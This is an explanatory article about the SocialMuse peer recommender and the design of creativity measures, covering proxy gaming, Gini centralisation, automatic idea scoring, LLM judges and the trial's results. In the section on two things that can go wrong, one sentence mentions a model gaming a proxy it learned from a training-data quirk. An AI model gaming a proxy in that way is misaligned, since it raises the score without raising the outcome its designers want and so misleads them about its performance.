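# Optimising a Recommender for Creativity: Proxy Gaming and Unintended Changes to Group Structure

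## Recommending people to raise creativity: the basic ideas

A doctoral student looking for research ideas on an academic networking site will usually start with the stars of the field, because they are the most visible people there. A peer recommender, a system that suggests which people a user should follow or connect with, could instead suggest two less obvious people: one who works on a neighbouring problem with unfamiliar methods, and one whom hardly any other student follows. *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (Baten, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar hypothetical student to illustrate a peer recommender with an unusual aim, helping the student's own ideas stand out. The researchers built such a system, SocialMuse, and tested it in a randomised experiment with 420 people.

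### What peer recommenders usually optimise

Most peer recommenders aim to increase connection and activity. According to Meta's public page *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (December 2024), Facebook's software gathers candidate profiles, such as friends of a user's friends or members of the same groups, and ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each. To do this, it predicts, among other things, the chance that the user will send a friend request and the chance that the other person will accept it. Snapchat's engineers have similar aims. *GiGL* (2025), a paper on the software Snapchat uses to learn from its social network, reports the success of changes to friend recommendation as percentage gains in business measures such as new friends made and new friendships with communication in both directions.

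A creativity objective, meaning the creative outcome that the designers want to raise, is harder to work with than an objective based on friendships. Friend requests are recorded, whereas inspiration often leaves no trace, even online. Whether an idea stands out also depends on what everyone else has come up with, and so partly on whom they follow, while a friendship depends mostly on the two people involved. A recommendation that helps one student can therefore become a bad one once a hundred others have received it too.

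The two aims need not always conflict. Snapchat's engineers found that searching for candidates from a user's own position in the network could limit variety, and that searching from the positions of the user's friends improved the business measures. But those measures don't track whether anyone had better ideas afterwards.

### Bricks, egos and alters

To study how people inspire one another, researchers need a task that produces many ideas quickly and a network in which they can see every source of inspiration. For the task, they often use the Alternate Uses Test, devised by the psychologist J. P. Guilford. A participant reads the name of an everyday object and its common use (a brick, for building) and lists other uses that are novel but appropriate. Examples in a University of Rochester article include using a pencil as a dart and a shoe as a hammer. The test measures divergent thinking,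 the ability to produce many varied answers rather than find the one correct answer.

Baten, Bagley and colleagues (2019), in *Creativity in temporal social networks*, divided participants into alters, who supplied ideas, and egos, who read those ideas for inspiration. Six alters first listed their ideas alone. Eighteen egos then followed two alters each, initially arranged so that every alter had six followers. In each of five rounds, which used different objects, an ego had three minutes to list ideas independently, read the two alters' ideas, and then had three more minutes to add new ones. The ego then rated all six alters' ideas for novelty and could change which two to follow. The SocialMuse trial kept this arrangement and added a recommendation when egos chose whom to follow.

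Because the alters record their ideas in advance and the egos never see each other's lists, influence runs only from alters to egos, and the researchers know exactly who saw what. This makes the experiment less realistic, since a doctoral student, for example, gives ideas as well as taking them. Thinking up uses for a brick is also hardly like a real creative problem, as the 2019 paper acknowledges.

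### Stimulation against redundancy

Seeing ideas from good sources helps people come up with their own. The usual explanation is that memory stores related concepts close together, so people list the obvious answers first and then run out. An idea from someone who thinks differently can lead them to concepts they would not have reached alone. This effect is called stimulation, and it is a reason to recommend the most original people to everybody.

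But everybody then draws on the same ideas. Redundancy, the overlap between the ideas of different people in a group, can grow even when each person works independently. A use for a brick that seems original to one ego adds little to the group if the same alter has prompted five other egos to write it down too.

The 2019 experiment found signs of both effects among its 288 participants. Egos tended to follow the alters with the most novel and unusual ideas, although they couldn't see follower counts. Those who followed no popular alter did worst on all three creativity measures, though not every comparison was statistically significant. Novelty ratings were the only measure on which egos who followed two popular alters did significantly better than those who followed one, and that result was borderline (p = 0.049). These findings are associations, since many egos chose their own alters, and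 people who choose well may also have better ideas.

The evidence on redundancy is slightly less clear. When egos could choose their alters, pairs with both alters in common had more similar ideas by the fifth round than pairs who shared one or none. But when Baten and colleagues made egos keep their original alters, this difference did not appear, and ideas grew more alike over the rounds whether or not two egos shared an alter. Some of the similarity in the first condition may therefore come from like-minded people choosing the same alters. Overall, egos who could choose their alters did not reliably outperform egos who could not. This is consistent with the gain from better sources and the loss from shared ones roughly cancelling out, but also with both being small.

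A simulation in the same paper covers the two extremes of this tension. If egos who see the same idea always respond with different ideas, the group does best when everyone follows the top alters. If they always respond with the same idea, this arrangement produces no rare ideas. Human groups fall somewhere in between, and how far a recommender should spread people out depends on where they fall.

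*From semantic memory to collective creativity* (Ahmed and Baten, 2026) obtained both effects from a simulation that assumes neither. Each simulated person has a memory made of linked concepts and generates ideas by wandering along the links from a starting concept. They take inspiration by copying links from someone else's walk. The less two people's first walks overlapped, the more the recipient gained, and shared sources produced redundancy across the network. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the simulation doesn't show how strong either effect is in people.

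The shared source can also be an AI. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen and Singla (2026) ran a large crowdsourcing study of story writing and hypothesis generation. Current AI agents could improve the quality of what people produced, but diversity across the group declined as more people used them. More varied agent policies reduced this decline, and a wider choice of people to follow might have a similar effect.

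In the University of Rochester article, Baten advised managers to decentralise their teams if a whole office looks to one person for good ideas. Decentralising means reducing centralisation, the degree to which followers are concentrated on a few people. The advice is sound only up to a point, because spreading followers too widely sends some of them to poor sources.

### Two things that can go wrong

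A platform cannot observe creativity directly, so its designers pick a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. SocialMuse uses the marginal distinct idea count, the number of a person's ideas that nobody in the group had already submitted. It predicts this count for each possible pair of alters and recommends the pair with the highest predicted count.

Proxy gaming means raising a proxy without raising what it stands for. The system, its users or its designers can do it, with or without intending to. For example, a model can game a proxy because it learned a quirk in its training data, and a user can game one to earn a bonus. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, which has several variants.

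A structural side effect is a change in the pattern of connections that the designers did not specify as a goal. It is measured against the counterfactual baseline, which is what the network would have become without the recommender. In the 2019 experiment, followers became concentrated on a few alters even without a recommender, so a network being more centralised at the end of a trial than at the start is not enough to show a side effect. A side effect may be good for the group, bad for it, or of no consequence.

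Either problem can occur without the other:

- **Proxy gaming alone.** Users learn that the site counts new ideas, and they begin to split one idea into several. "Hold down a tarpaulin" becomes three entries, for a tarpaulin, a tablecloth and a newspaper, and the software counts all three. Scores go up, the ideas are no better, and everyone follows the same people as before.
- **A structural side effect alone.** A recommender sends many students away from two famous professors and towards lesser-known researchers. Independent judges agree that the students' ideas have improved, so the score was honest. The professors have nevertheless lost much of their audience, and no one at the company decided that they should.

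A designer who checks only whether ideas improved would miss the second case, and one who checks only follower counts would miss the first.

### Putting a number on centralisation

The creativity experiments measure centralisation with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures inequality in follower counts, and 0 means that all alters have equally many followers. If there are *S* alters, alter *i* has *d<sub>i</sub>* followers and *F* is the total number of follows, the formula that Baten and colleagues use comes to

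$$G = \frac{1}{2SF}\sum_{i,j}|d_i - d_j|$$

The formula adds up the gaps in follower count between each alter and every other alter, then divides by 2*SF* to scale the result. The researchers use each alter's share of the follows, but raw follower counts give the same answer and are easier to work with by hand.

If six alters have 12, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 followers, there are 36 follows in all. The gaps between the first alter and the other five are 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which sum to 36. The second alter's gaps to the remaining four add 16, and the later alters' gaps add 8, 5 and 1, for a total of 66. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each direction, so the sum is 132. Dividing this by 2 × 6 × 36 = 432 gives about 0.31.

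The network is so small that one ego's decision can noticeably change the coefficient. If one ego replaces the most popular alter with the least popular, the counts become 11, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 3, and the coefficient falls from 0.31 to 0.26.

The coefficient nominally runs from 0 to 1, but it cannot exceed 0.67 in the ego and alter network. Each of the 18 egos must follow exactly two different alters, so no alter can have more than 18 of the 36 follows. Moving a follow from a less popular alter to a more popular one always raises the coefficient, so it is highest when all 18 egos follow the same two alters. The counts are then 18, 18, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Eight pairs of alters have a gap of 18, which gives a total of 144, or 288 when each pair is counted twice, and 288 divided by 432 is 0.67.

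| Followers of the six alters | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| 12, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 0.31 |
| 15, 6, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.31 |
| 18, 18, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |

More generally, if every ego follows *k* of S alters, the ceiling is 1 − *k*/S. A value of 0.31 in the experiment is therefore nearly half of the ceiling. On a platform where each user follows a few hundred people out of millions, the ceiling is practically 1, and 0.31 would indicate a fairly even network. This means that laboratory and platform figures are not directly comparable.

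The coefficient is also identical for the networks in the two middle rows of the table, although popularity tapers off gradually in one and a single star has 15 of the 18 egos as followers in the other. Nor does it depend on who is popular. If the best and worst alters swapped audiences, the coefficient would stay the same, but the egos' sources of inspiration would get much worse.

A designer first has to choose a measure of creativity, then build the recommender and test whether higher predicted scores lead to better ideas. Next, the designer has to predict how the recommendations will change the network's structure, judge whether that change would be harmful, check whether the system is rewarded for causing it, and measure the actual change against the counterfactual baseline. Safeguards come last because the right ones depend on the results of the earlier steps.

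## Choosing the creativity measure

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both novel and appropriate. Most of the measures available to a designer cover only novelty. Some compare an idea with other people's ideas, and others with the rest of the same person's list, the object in the question, or a judge's sense of what is ordinary. Scores on any of these measures can rise without the ideas getting better.

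### Counting ideas that nobody else had

SocialMuse's proxy, the marginal distinct idea count, compares a person's ideas with the group's pool. In the trial, it covered only the second attempt each ego made in a round, after they had read the alters' ideas. The pool held the ideas of egos who had already finished that round. The non-redundant idea count is stricter. It includes only ideas that no one else in the group submits, earlier or later, so it can't be calculated until the whole group has finished.

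Suppose Ana's uses for a brick are a doorstop and a drum, Ben's are a doorstop and a bookend, and Cleo's are a drum and a pigment. If they take part in that order, their marginal counts are 2 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. In the reverse order, Cleo gets 2, Ben gets 2 and Ana gets 0. Their non-redundant counts are 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 1 for Cleo in either order.

Taking part early is therefore an easy way to raise the marginal count. Baten and colleagues found that the count fell by about 0.13 for each additional ego in the network, or roughly two ideas between the first ego and the eighteenth. The non-redundant count removes this advantage, but it excludes good ideas that two people reach independently. Neither count measures quality, and an odd detail can raise the non-redundant count if "prop open a greenhouse door" is put in a different category from "doorstop".

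Both counts depend on somebody deciding which answers express the same idea. For the SocialMuse trial, one researcher sorted all the answers into bins, and two assistants independently sorted the answers of a random quarter of the participants. The non-redundant totals from the assistants' sorting correlated with the researcher's at 0.86 and 0.82. These correlations show good agreement about which participants did well, but they don't guarantee agreement about how many ideas there were. *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) compared two annotators who had sorted ideas from 109 SocialMuse participants. One used about 400 bins per object and the other about 231, but the resulting originality scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the formula. So comparing two groups is fairly safe if the same person codes both, but a raw number of distinct ideas means little without the coding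 rules.

A platform would need software to sort the answers. Bangash and colleagues built a system that finds the ten existing bins most similar to a new answer and asks a language model whether the answer rephrases any of them. Its originality scores correlated at 0.89 with those of the annotator who used more bins, while the two annotators' scores, calculated with the same formula, correlated at 0.77. Automatic counting therefore looks practical, at least for short answers about everyday objects.

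### Variety and semantic distance

The Creativity Quotient ignores other people and looks at how varied one person's ideas are. Snyder, Mitchell and colleagues, in *The Creativity Quotient*, started from the intuition that uses in radically different categories are worth more than uses in the same category. In the version that Baten and colleagues used, software breaks a person's ideas into concepts and looks them up in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Two concepts get a high similarity, up to a maximum of 1, if they are close together in this hierarchy. The score is

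$$Q = N - I_m$$

where *N* is the number of concepts and *I<sub>m</sub>* is the information they share. To find *I<sub>m</sub>*, the software joins all the concepts into a single tree, choosing the links so that their similarities have the highest possible total, and takes that total.

Suppose a person's concepts are a doorstop, a paperweight and a drum. Suppose the similarities are 0.8 between doorstop and paperweight, 0.3 between doorstop and drum, and 0.2 between paperweight and drum. The best tree uses the first two links, so *I<sub>m</sub>* is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and *Q* is 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. A second person has three less related concepts, whose best tree has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, so their *Q* is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

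The first person can catch up without any new kind of idea. A tree that joins *N* concepts always has *N* − 1 links, so the formula is the same as

$$Q = 1 + \sum_{\text{links}} (1 - \text{similarity})$$

and an extra concept that is 0.8 similar to an existing one will typically add 0.2. Three more heavy objects for holding things in place would bring the first person up to 2.5. (A new concept can occasionally lower *Q*, if it sits between several others and links them more closely.) Since the software counts concepts rather than whole ideas, a wordier description of the same idea can have a similar effect. And if eighteen egos all submitted the same varied list, they would all receive the same high score.

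Semantic-distance scores measure how far an idea is in meaning from the object in the question. A language model or a simpler statistical program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. By this measure, "pen" is close to "paper" and far from "boat". SemDis, a public tool, averages this distance over several such programs.

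The weakness of semantic distance as a creativity measure is that nonsense also scores highly. *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Heinen and Johnson in which people supplied verbs for given nouns. Those who tried to be creative gave more distant answers than those who tried to be ordinary, but those who aimed for random answers gave the most distant ones. A system that maximised semantic distance would therefore favour random answers over creative ones.

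Beaty and colleagues tested how well SemDis works on alternative uses. In their first study, 175 people each gave a single creative use for 23 objects out of a set of 46. Only 13 of the 46 objects produced scores that reliably measured the same thing, and for those the average SemDis score correlated at 0.35 with human ratings of creativity. Of the five objects in the SocialMuse data (a shoe, a button, a key, a wooden pencil and an automobile tyre), only the pencil is among the 13, and two have the kind of compound name that the researchers advise against. This is a reason to give the trial's SemDis scores less weight, though it doesn't invalidate them. Penn State researchers run a scoring platform with multilingual distance models, but the university says these have been validated only for the Alternate Uses Test and their performance can vary by language, so a site for research ideas would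 need its own validation study.

Scores on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible, are only loosely linked to creativity outside the laboratory. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's scores on this task correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with their scores on the Alternate Uses Test. According to two meta-analyses, those scores in turn correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with the creative achievements that people report. A simple program can also do well on the noun task by repeatedly picking distant words. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

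### Longer lists score higher

Both idea counts grow when people write more, and *Q* usually does too. An ego's best SemDis score, which the SocialMuse trial compared, also tends to grow, because it is the maximum over more ideas. If one idea in ten is excellent, whoever writes it, a list of five has a 41% chance of containing an excellent idea and a list of ten has a 65% chance.

This matters for interpreting the SocialMuse trial, in which egos with recommendations did better on all four measures. These results may not be independent confirmation, because a recommender that merely encouraged people to write more would tend to raise all four measures, and the reported comparisons do not adjust for the number of ideas. Baten and colleagues also told the egos that non-redundant ideas counted towards their performance and paid a $5 bonus to the top five in each trial, which gave both groups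 a reason to write as much as they could.

There are several ways to control for idea count, and none is perfect:

- **Divide by the number of ideas.** Bangash and colleagues did this for their originality scores. The correlation with the Creativity Quotient was 0.40 after dividing and 0.48 before, which is what one would expect if idea count inflates both measures, though the two figures are too close to prove it. A person can raise an average by withholding ordinary ideas.
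- **Score only the best idea.** Beaty and colleagues list this among the remedies. It is better than adding up all the scores, but it leaves the advantage of extra draws.
- **Ask everyone for the same number of ideas, such as two or three.** This removes the problem at its source. The cost is that it hides a real benefit if inspiration helps people keep going after they would otherwise have run out.

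For a recommender, it seems best to use the third option for the main comparison and to report separately how many ideas people write when they are free to continue.

### Human and automatic judges

Human ratings come closest to what most people mean by creativity, and a rater can consider both whether an idea is unusual and whether it would work. But raters disagree, and they tire when reading thousands of answers. They also tend to give longer answers higher marks, so a user can raise their score by adding detail. A rater who sees one idea at a time can't tell that fifty other users have submitted it too.

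Recommendations can also bias users' ratings. In the SocialMuse trial, egos rated the same idea from the same alter as slightly more novel if the system had recommended that alter to them. The difference was only 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but a designer who relied on such ratings would be giving the recommender credit for the effect of its own endorsement. Outside raters who don't know what the system recommended avoid this bias.

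Language models are cheaper judges, but length affects them too. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic scores for 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork. About a quarter came from 81 psychology students and the rest from ChatGPT-4o. Two trained people scored the uses, as did ChatGPT-4o and OCSAI and CLAUS, two models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. The human raters ranked the more creative half of the students first, ChatGPT-4o second and the other students last, whereas all three automatic judges ranked ChatGPT-4o first.

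The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea and ran the automatic judges again. The average score ChatGPT-4o gave its own ideas fell from 3.49 to 2.06 out of 5, while the average it gave the more creative students' ideas fell only from 3.07 to 2.78. All three judges now scored those students highest, although for OCSAI the lead was not quite statistically significant.

Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine ideas disappears once elaboration is controlled for. This is convincing for ChatGPT-4o but less so for OCSAI, whose average score for machine ideas fell only from 2.87 to 2.77 after the answers were trimmed to their core ideas. The study split the students by each judge's own scores, so the top half was bound to look good. OCSAI gave core ideas from the two halves 2.80 and 2.46, which suggests that it still rated machine ideas above those of the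 students as a whole. The paper also cites an earlier study by Arora and colleagues in which OCSAI preferred machine ideas even after the same trimming. No human rated the trimmed answers, and the trimming may have removed some of what made an idea good.

Similar problems occur with longer texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had human readers and a model judge rate 100 short stories by people and 100 by language models on creativity and ten related qualities. The readers rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. The judge gave every machine story the full 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. On the human stories, its rank correlation with readers was 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01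 for surprise. There was little variation to correlate because the judge gave nearly every story top marks, but this also makes it no use for comparing recommenders.

Tutone and colleagues also tried seven standard statistical measures of text, such as how varied the wording is. Most of their correlations with the readers' ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2. One of the measures, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity.

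Better procedures can bring model judges much closer to human raters. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 responses to a six-step problem-solving task set in future scenarios. When recent models scored the responses directly, their agreement with human scores averaged 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When one model extracted the evidence relevant to each criterion and another assigned scores from that evidence without seeing the original response, agreement rose to 0.64. On the originality of alternative uses, it rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Low agreement therefore depends partly on how people use these judges, and a designer should test the exact model and instructions against human raters before relying on them.

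### Creative individuals and creative groups

"Make our users more creative" can mean that each user has better ideas, or that the users as a group have a wider range of ideas. The marginal distinct idea count is attractive because it connects the two. In the brick example, the three counts add up to 4 in either order, which is the number of different ideas in the group. The sum always equals the number of different ideas if the count covers everything people write. But increasing one person's count does not necessarily increase the total, since Ana may get to an idea before Ben, who would have had it anyway.

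Measures that score one person at a time can rise while the range of the group's ideas shrinks. Schapiro and colleagues found this in language models. When they compared five models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, the average score on the noun task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words that a model used across 40 attempts fell from 296 to 97. GPT-5.4, the best scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Across 55 models, scores on the noun task predicted performance in creative writing, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 on three benchmarks, but none of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were. People who score well on such tests may not all converge on one word, but a high individual score is still not enough to establish group diversity.

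Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, offer a way to measure the group side. Their concern is that many people who draw on the same language model will end up with similar ideas. They define crowding as the average similarity between two outputs from the same source, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ideas overlap as well, so they compare crowding in the model's outputs, *κ<sub>A</sub>*, with crowding among people who worked without AI on the same task, *κ<sub>H</sub>*. This gives an excess-crowding coefficient and a human-relative diversity ratio:

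$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \kappa_A - \kappa_H) \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{1-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_H}$$

At *ρ* = 1, which the paper calls parity, the model's outputs are as varied as people's. When *ρ* is below 1, they are more crowded than people's, and *Δ* is positive. For advertising slogans, crowding was about 0.60 among people and 0.93 for GPT-5.4. The excess *Δ* is therefore about 0.33, and the ratio *ρ* is 0.07 divided by 0.40, or about 0.18.

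The study used 87 human stories, 659 slogans for a smartphone from 95 people, and 3,047 alternative uses from 109 SocialMuse participants. Each model produced 50 outputs for every story prompt, object or product. The last column of the table is based on a yes-or-no judgement of whether two answers express the same use, rather than on similarity of meaning.

| Diversity ratio *ρ* | Stories | Slogans | Alternative uses | Alternative uses, same concept |
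| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

All the ratios are below parity, but how far below depends heavily on the definition of similarity. Gemini's answers look much more crowded than people's when similarity is measured by meaning, but only slightly more crowded when it is measured by concept. The ratios also depend on the instructions as much as on the model. When Azad and Baten asked the models to write as people with 32 different personality profiles, the ratio rose in eight of nine cases, and GPT-5.4's ratio for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93.

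The paper goes on to estimate what crowding costs a user when *X* other people use the same model. If *γ* is the value of having a distinctive idea, the expected loss is

$$C = \gamma\,(1 - e^{-X\Delta})$$

With ten other users, the loss is between 73% and 96% of *γ*. These figures are probably too high, because the formula treats *Δ* as the extra probability that two ideas clash, and an average similarity of meaning is not a probability. For Gemini on alternative uses, the same-concept measure, which is a probability, gives a *Δ* of at most 0.06. The loss is then at most 46% of *γ*, compared with 76% using similarity of meaning.

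The ratio is useful for a peer recommender if we replace the model's outputs with ideas from users who receive recommendations, and use ideas from comparable users without recommendations as the baseline. A ratio below 1 would mean that the recommender is making people's ideas more alike. A group of users can raise the ratio by submitting random answers, but one user can't easily raise it alone.

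### From an objective to a set of measures

A designer can turn all this into a procedure, here for the networking site for doctoral students.

1. **State the objective in words, including whose ideas should improve and compared with what.** For example: "Students should propose research ideas that experienced researchers consider worth pursuing and that other students on the site are not already proposing." This sentence covers both individual quality and group diversity, so no single measure in this section can stand for all of it.

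2. **Choose one measure to optimise.** The marginal distinct idea count is a reasonable choice if every student submits exactly three ideas and the coding rules stay fixed. Splitting one idea into three would then use up all three places. The designer should also vary the order in which students take part, or adjust for it.

3. **Hold back other measures that fail in different ways.** The system should not train on them, the designers should not use them to choose between versions, and users should not earn rewards for them. The non-redundant count is a poor check on the marginal count because it depends on the same coding and the same idea of rarity. Blind ratings by outside researchers, with ideas cut to a similar length, are a better one. The diversity ratio is another, preferably with a definition of similarity that does not use the same bins.

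4. **Measure appropriateness as well as novelty.** Baten and colleagues discarded answers that did not meet the task's requirements before counting the rest. It helps to report how many answers each group lost this way, because a recommender that produces more distinct ideas and also more unusable ones may only be making people more random. Checking whether a brick could serve as a drum takes seconds, but judging whether a research idea is feasible takes an expert, so the site would probably have to rate a random sample.

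## From prediction to recommendation: the SocialMuse system and its trial

SocialMuse has to recommend alters before anyone knows what ideas they will prompt, so it predicts its proxy, the marginal distinct idea count. The researchers trained a model on data from earlier experiments to make this prediction, then used it to compare every pair of alters that an ego could follow in the next round.

### Training on 360 earlier egos

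The training data came from three experiments by the same research group, all of which used egos, alters and the same five objects in the same order. The 2019 experiment by Baten and colleagues supplied the 108 egos who could choose their alters. Another 180 came from *Cues to gender and racial identity reduce creativity in diverse social networks* (Baten, Aslin and colleagues, 2021), in which half the egos saw avatars showing each alter's gender and race. The last 72 came from *Novel idea generation in social networks* (Baten, Aslin and colleagues, 2022), which tested the effect of displaying alters' follower counts. The training data included only the egos from that experiment who saw no counts.

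None of these people had a recommender, so the model learned from the alters that people chose or kept on their own. The data also covered fewer alters than egos, with 72 alters in all, and half of the egos drew on only twelve of them.

To calculate the marginal distinct idea counts, the researchers rebuilt each network of 18 egos one person at a time, in the order the egos had originally finished. Because the inputs describe the previous round, the first round could not serve as a target. Each ego therefore provided four examples, for rounds two to five, for a total of 1,440.

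For each example, the researchers calculated 36 candidate inputs, and software selected the most useful ones:

- **Semantic features (23).** These describe what people wrote in the previous round. Three are Creativity Quotients, which measure the variety of the ego's own ideas, and one is the sum of the two alters' quotients. Another eighteen measure the semantic distance between the ego's ideas and the alters', or between the two alters' ideas. The last is the number of alters whose gender differs from the ego's.
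- **Network features (12).** These include the number of egos in the network so far and the Gini coefficient of the alters' follower counts. The other ten describe how much the egos' choices of alters overlap.
- **The round (1).** This lets the model adjust for easier and harder objects.

The gender feature draws on a finding from the 2021 experiment. When egos could see who the alters were, the odds that they would keep an alter of their own gender were 82% higher. Alters of the same gender also had more similar ideas than alters of different genders, so an ego who sticks to one gender may get a narrower range of inspiration.

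To measure overlap, the software builds a second network that contains only egos. It links two egos if they follow an alter in common, and the link counts double if they share both alters. Suppose Ana follows alters 1 and 2, while Ben and Cleo both follow alters 2 and 3. Ana then has a single link to each of the others, and Ben and Cleo have a double link to each other. From this network, the software can calculate how central each ego is and how tightly the egos cluster around the same alters.

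The researchers tried five kinds of model and chose XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested it on a fifth of the data, keeping each ego's four examples together so that the same person never appeared in both training and testing. Its R-squared was 32.6%, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. Its predictions were off by 1.44 ideas on average. Ridge regression, a much simpler linear method, reached an R-squared of 30.8%, so choosing XGBoost made little difference.

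With only semantic features, R-squared fell to 10.8%, and with only network features it was 26.3%. The comparison slightly favours the network features, which include the number of egos so far. Later egos score lower because fewer new ideas are left to find, so the gap is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems that who follows whom matters more than what people write.

### From fifteen predictions to one recommendation

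An ego follows two of six alters, so there are (6 × 5)/2 = 15 possible pairs. Egos take part one after another, so when SocialMuse advises an ego about the next round, it already has the earlier egos' choices. For each pair, it adds the two follows to the network of those choices as if the ego had already made them. It recalculates the features, predicts the ego's marginal distinct idea count, and recommends the pair with the highest prediction.

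Suppose that of three earlier egos, the first two chose alters 1 and 2, and the third chose alters 1 and 3. If the next ego also follows 1 and 2, it will share two alters with each of the first two egos and one with the third, but if it follows 4 and 5, it will share none. The semantic features also change, because alters 4 and 5 have different ideas from alters 1 and 2. The model combines the link and semantic features into a single number for each pair of alters.

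Some inputs are the same for all fifteen pairs, including the variety of the ego's own ideas and the number of egos so far. These help the model predict which egos will do well, but they are little help in choosing whom each ego should follow. The model's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its recommendations.

SocialMuse also displays one of two reasons, "Recommended for better inspiration" or "Recommended for reducing idea redundancy". It chooses between them using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. If the model predicts 2.5 ideas on average and 3.1 for one ego, that ego's SHAP values add up to 0.6. The variety of the ego's earlier ideas might contribute +0.5, the distance from the alters' ideas +0.3, and the size of the network −0.2.

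For each input, the software compares the absolute SHAP value for the best pair with the average absolute value for the other fourteen pairs. If the input with the largest gap is semantic, the software produces the message about inspiration; otherwise, it produces the one about redundancy.

Ignoring the signs can make the explanation misleading, because the message identifies the kind of input that most set the best pair apart, even if that input lowered the pair's prediction. Suppose clustering lowers the best pair's prediction by 0.3, while its average effect on the other pairs has a size of 0.1. The gap between these sizes is 0.2, and if no other input has a gap that large, the ego will see the message about redundancy, even though clustering counted against the pair.

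### The trial

The researchers recruited 420 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. They ran ten trials, each with 6 alters, 18 treated egos and 18 control egos, and assigned people to these roles at random. Both groups of egos in a trial saw the same alters' ideas, so differences between alters cannot explain differences between the groups.

The five rounds followed the same pattern as in the 2019 experiment. When rating the alters and choosing whom to follow next, treated egos saw SocialMuse's recommendation and the reason for it, while control egos chose unaided.

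Because treated egos could ignore the advice, the results show the effect of offering recommendations, which may be smaller than the effect of following them. The trial also had no group that received randomly chosen recommendations, so it can't separate the benefit of SocialMuse's choices from the benefit of receiving any recommendation with an encouraging reason.

Egos also had to justify their choices in writing every round, and they knew they would be tested on their memory of the alters' ideas. The researchers included these tasks to make people pay attention, and they suggest that real platforms do something similar. Without such tasks, the benefit might well be smaller, since people skim a lot of what they see online.

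Treated egos did better on every measure of creativity. The ranges in the table are the estimates plus or minus two standard errors.

| Measure | Control average | Difference with SocialMuse | Approximate 95% range | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal distinct ideas, per ego per round | 2.49 | +0.46 | 0.26 to 0.66 | +18% |
| Non-redundant ideas, per ego per round | 1.70 | +0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | +24% |
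| Distinct ideas, per network per round | 55.23 | +8.70 | 5.1 to 12.3 | +16% |
| Creativity Quotient, per ego per round | 6.52 | +0.70 | 0.24 to 1.16 | +11% |
| Best SemDis score, per ego per round | 1.05 | +0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 | +1% |

The gain in marginal distinct ideas is about one extra new idea every two rounds. An ego would get a similar boost from taking part three or four places earlier in the order. This is a useful improvement for a system that only suggests whom to follow.

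The gain for whole networks is the most persuasive of the five because it shows that treated egos added ideas that the group would otherwise have missed. But it isn't separate evidence from the gain in marginal distinct ideas, since 18 egos with 0.46 extra ideas each would add about 8.3 ideas to the network, close to the 8.7 that the researchers found.

The evidence is weaker for the measures furthest from the one SocialMuse maximises. The Creativity Quotient rose by 11%, but its range is wide, and the rise in SemDis is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.019). The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the measures have different scales and SemDis scores may vary little from person to person. Still, we would expect this pattern if SocialMuse mainly helped people find ideas that others had missed, and did less to make their best idea more unusual.

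The trial also tested the model on new people, since the earlier experiments had recruited participants through a different site, Amazon Mechanical Turk. But it used the same five objects as the training data, so the results don't show how well the model would work for a new object, let alone for research ideas.

### More even follower counts

The Gini coefficient of the alters' follower counts averaged 0.32 in the control networks and was 0.07 lower in the treated ones. The standard error was 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The average difference is equivalent to moving one or two of the 36 follows from the most popular alter to the least popular. Some alters in the treated networks were still much more popular than others.

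The difference was statistically significant only once a network had more than ten egos. This may be partly because a recommender can't change the coefficient much at the start of a round. The first ego follows two of the six alters, so the coefficient is 0.67 whichever two they are, and with two egos it can't be lower than 0.33. A few unusual choices can also hide the recommender's effect while the network is small.

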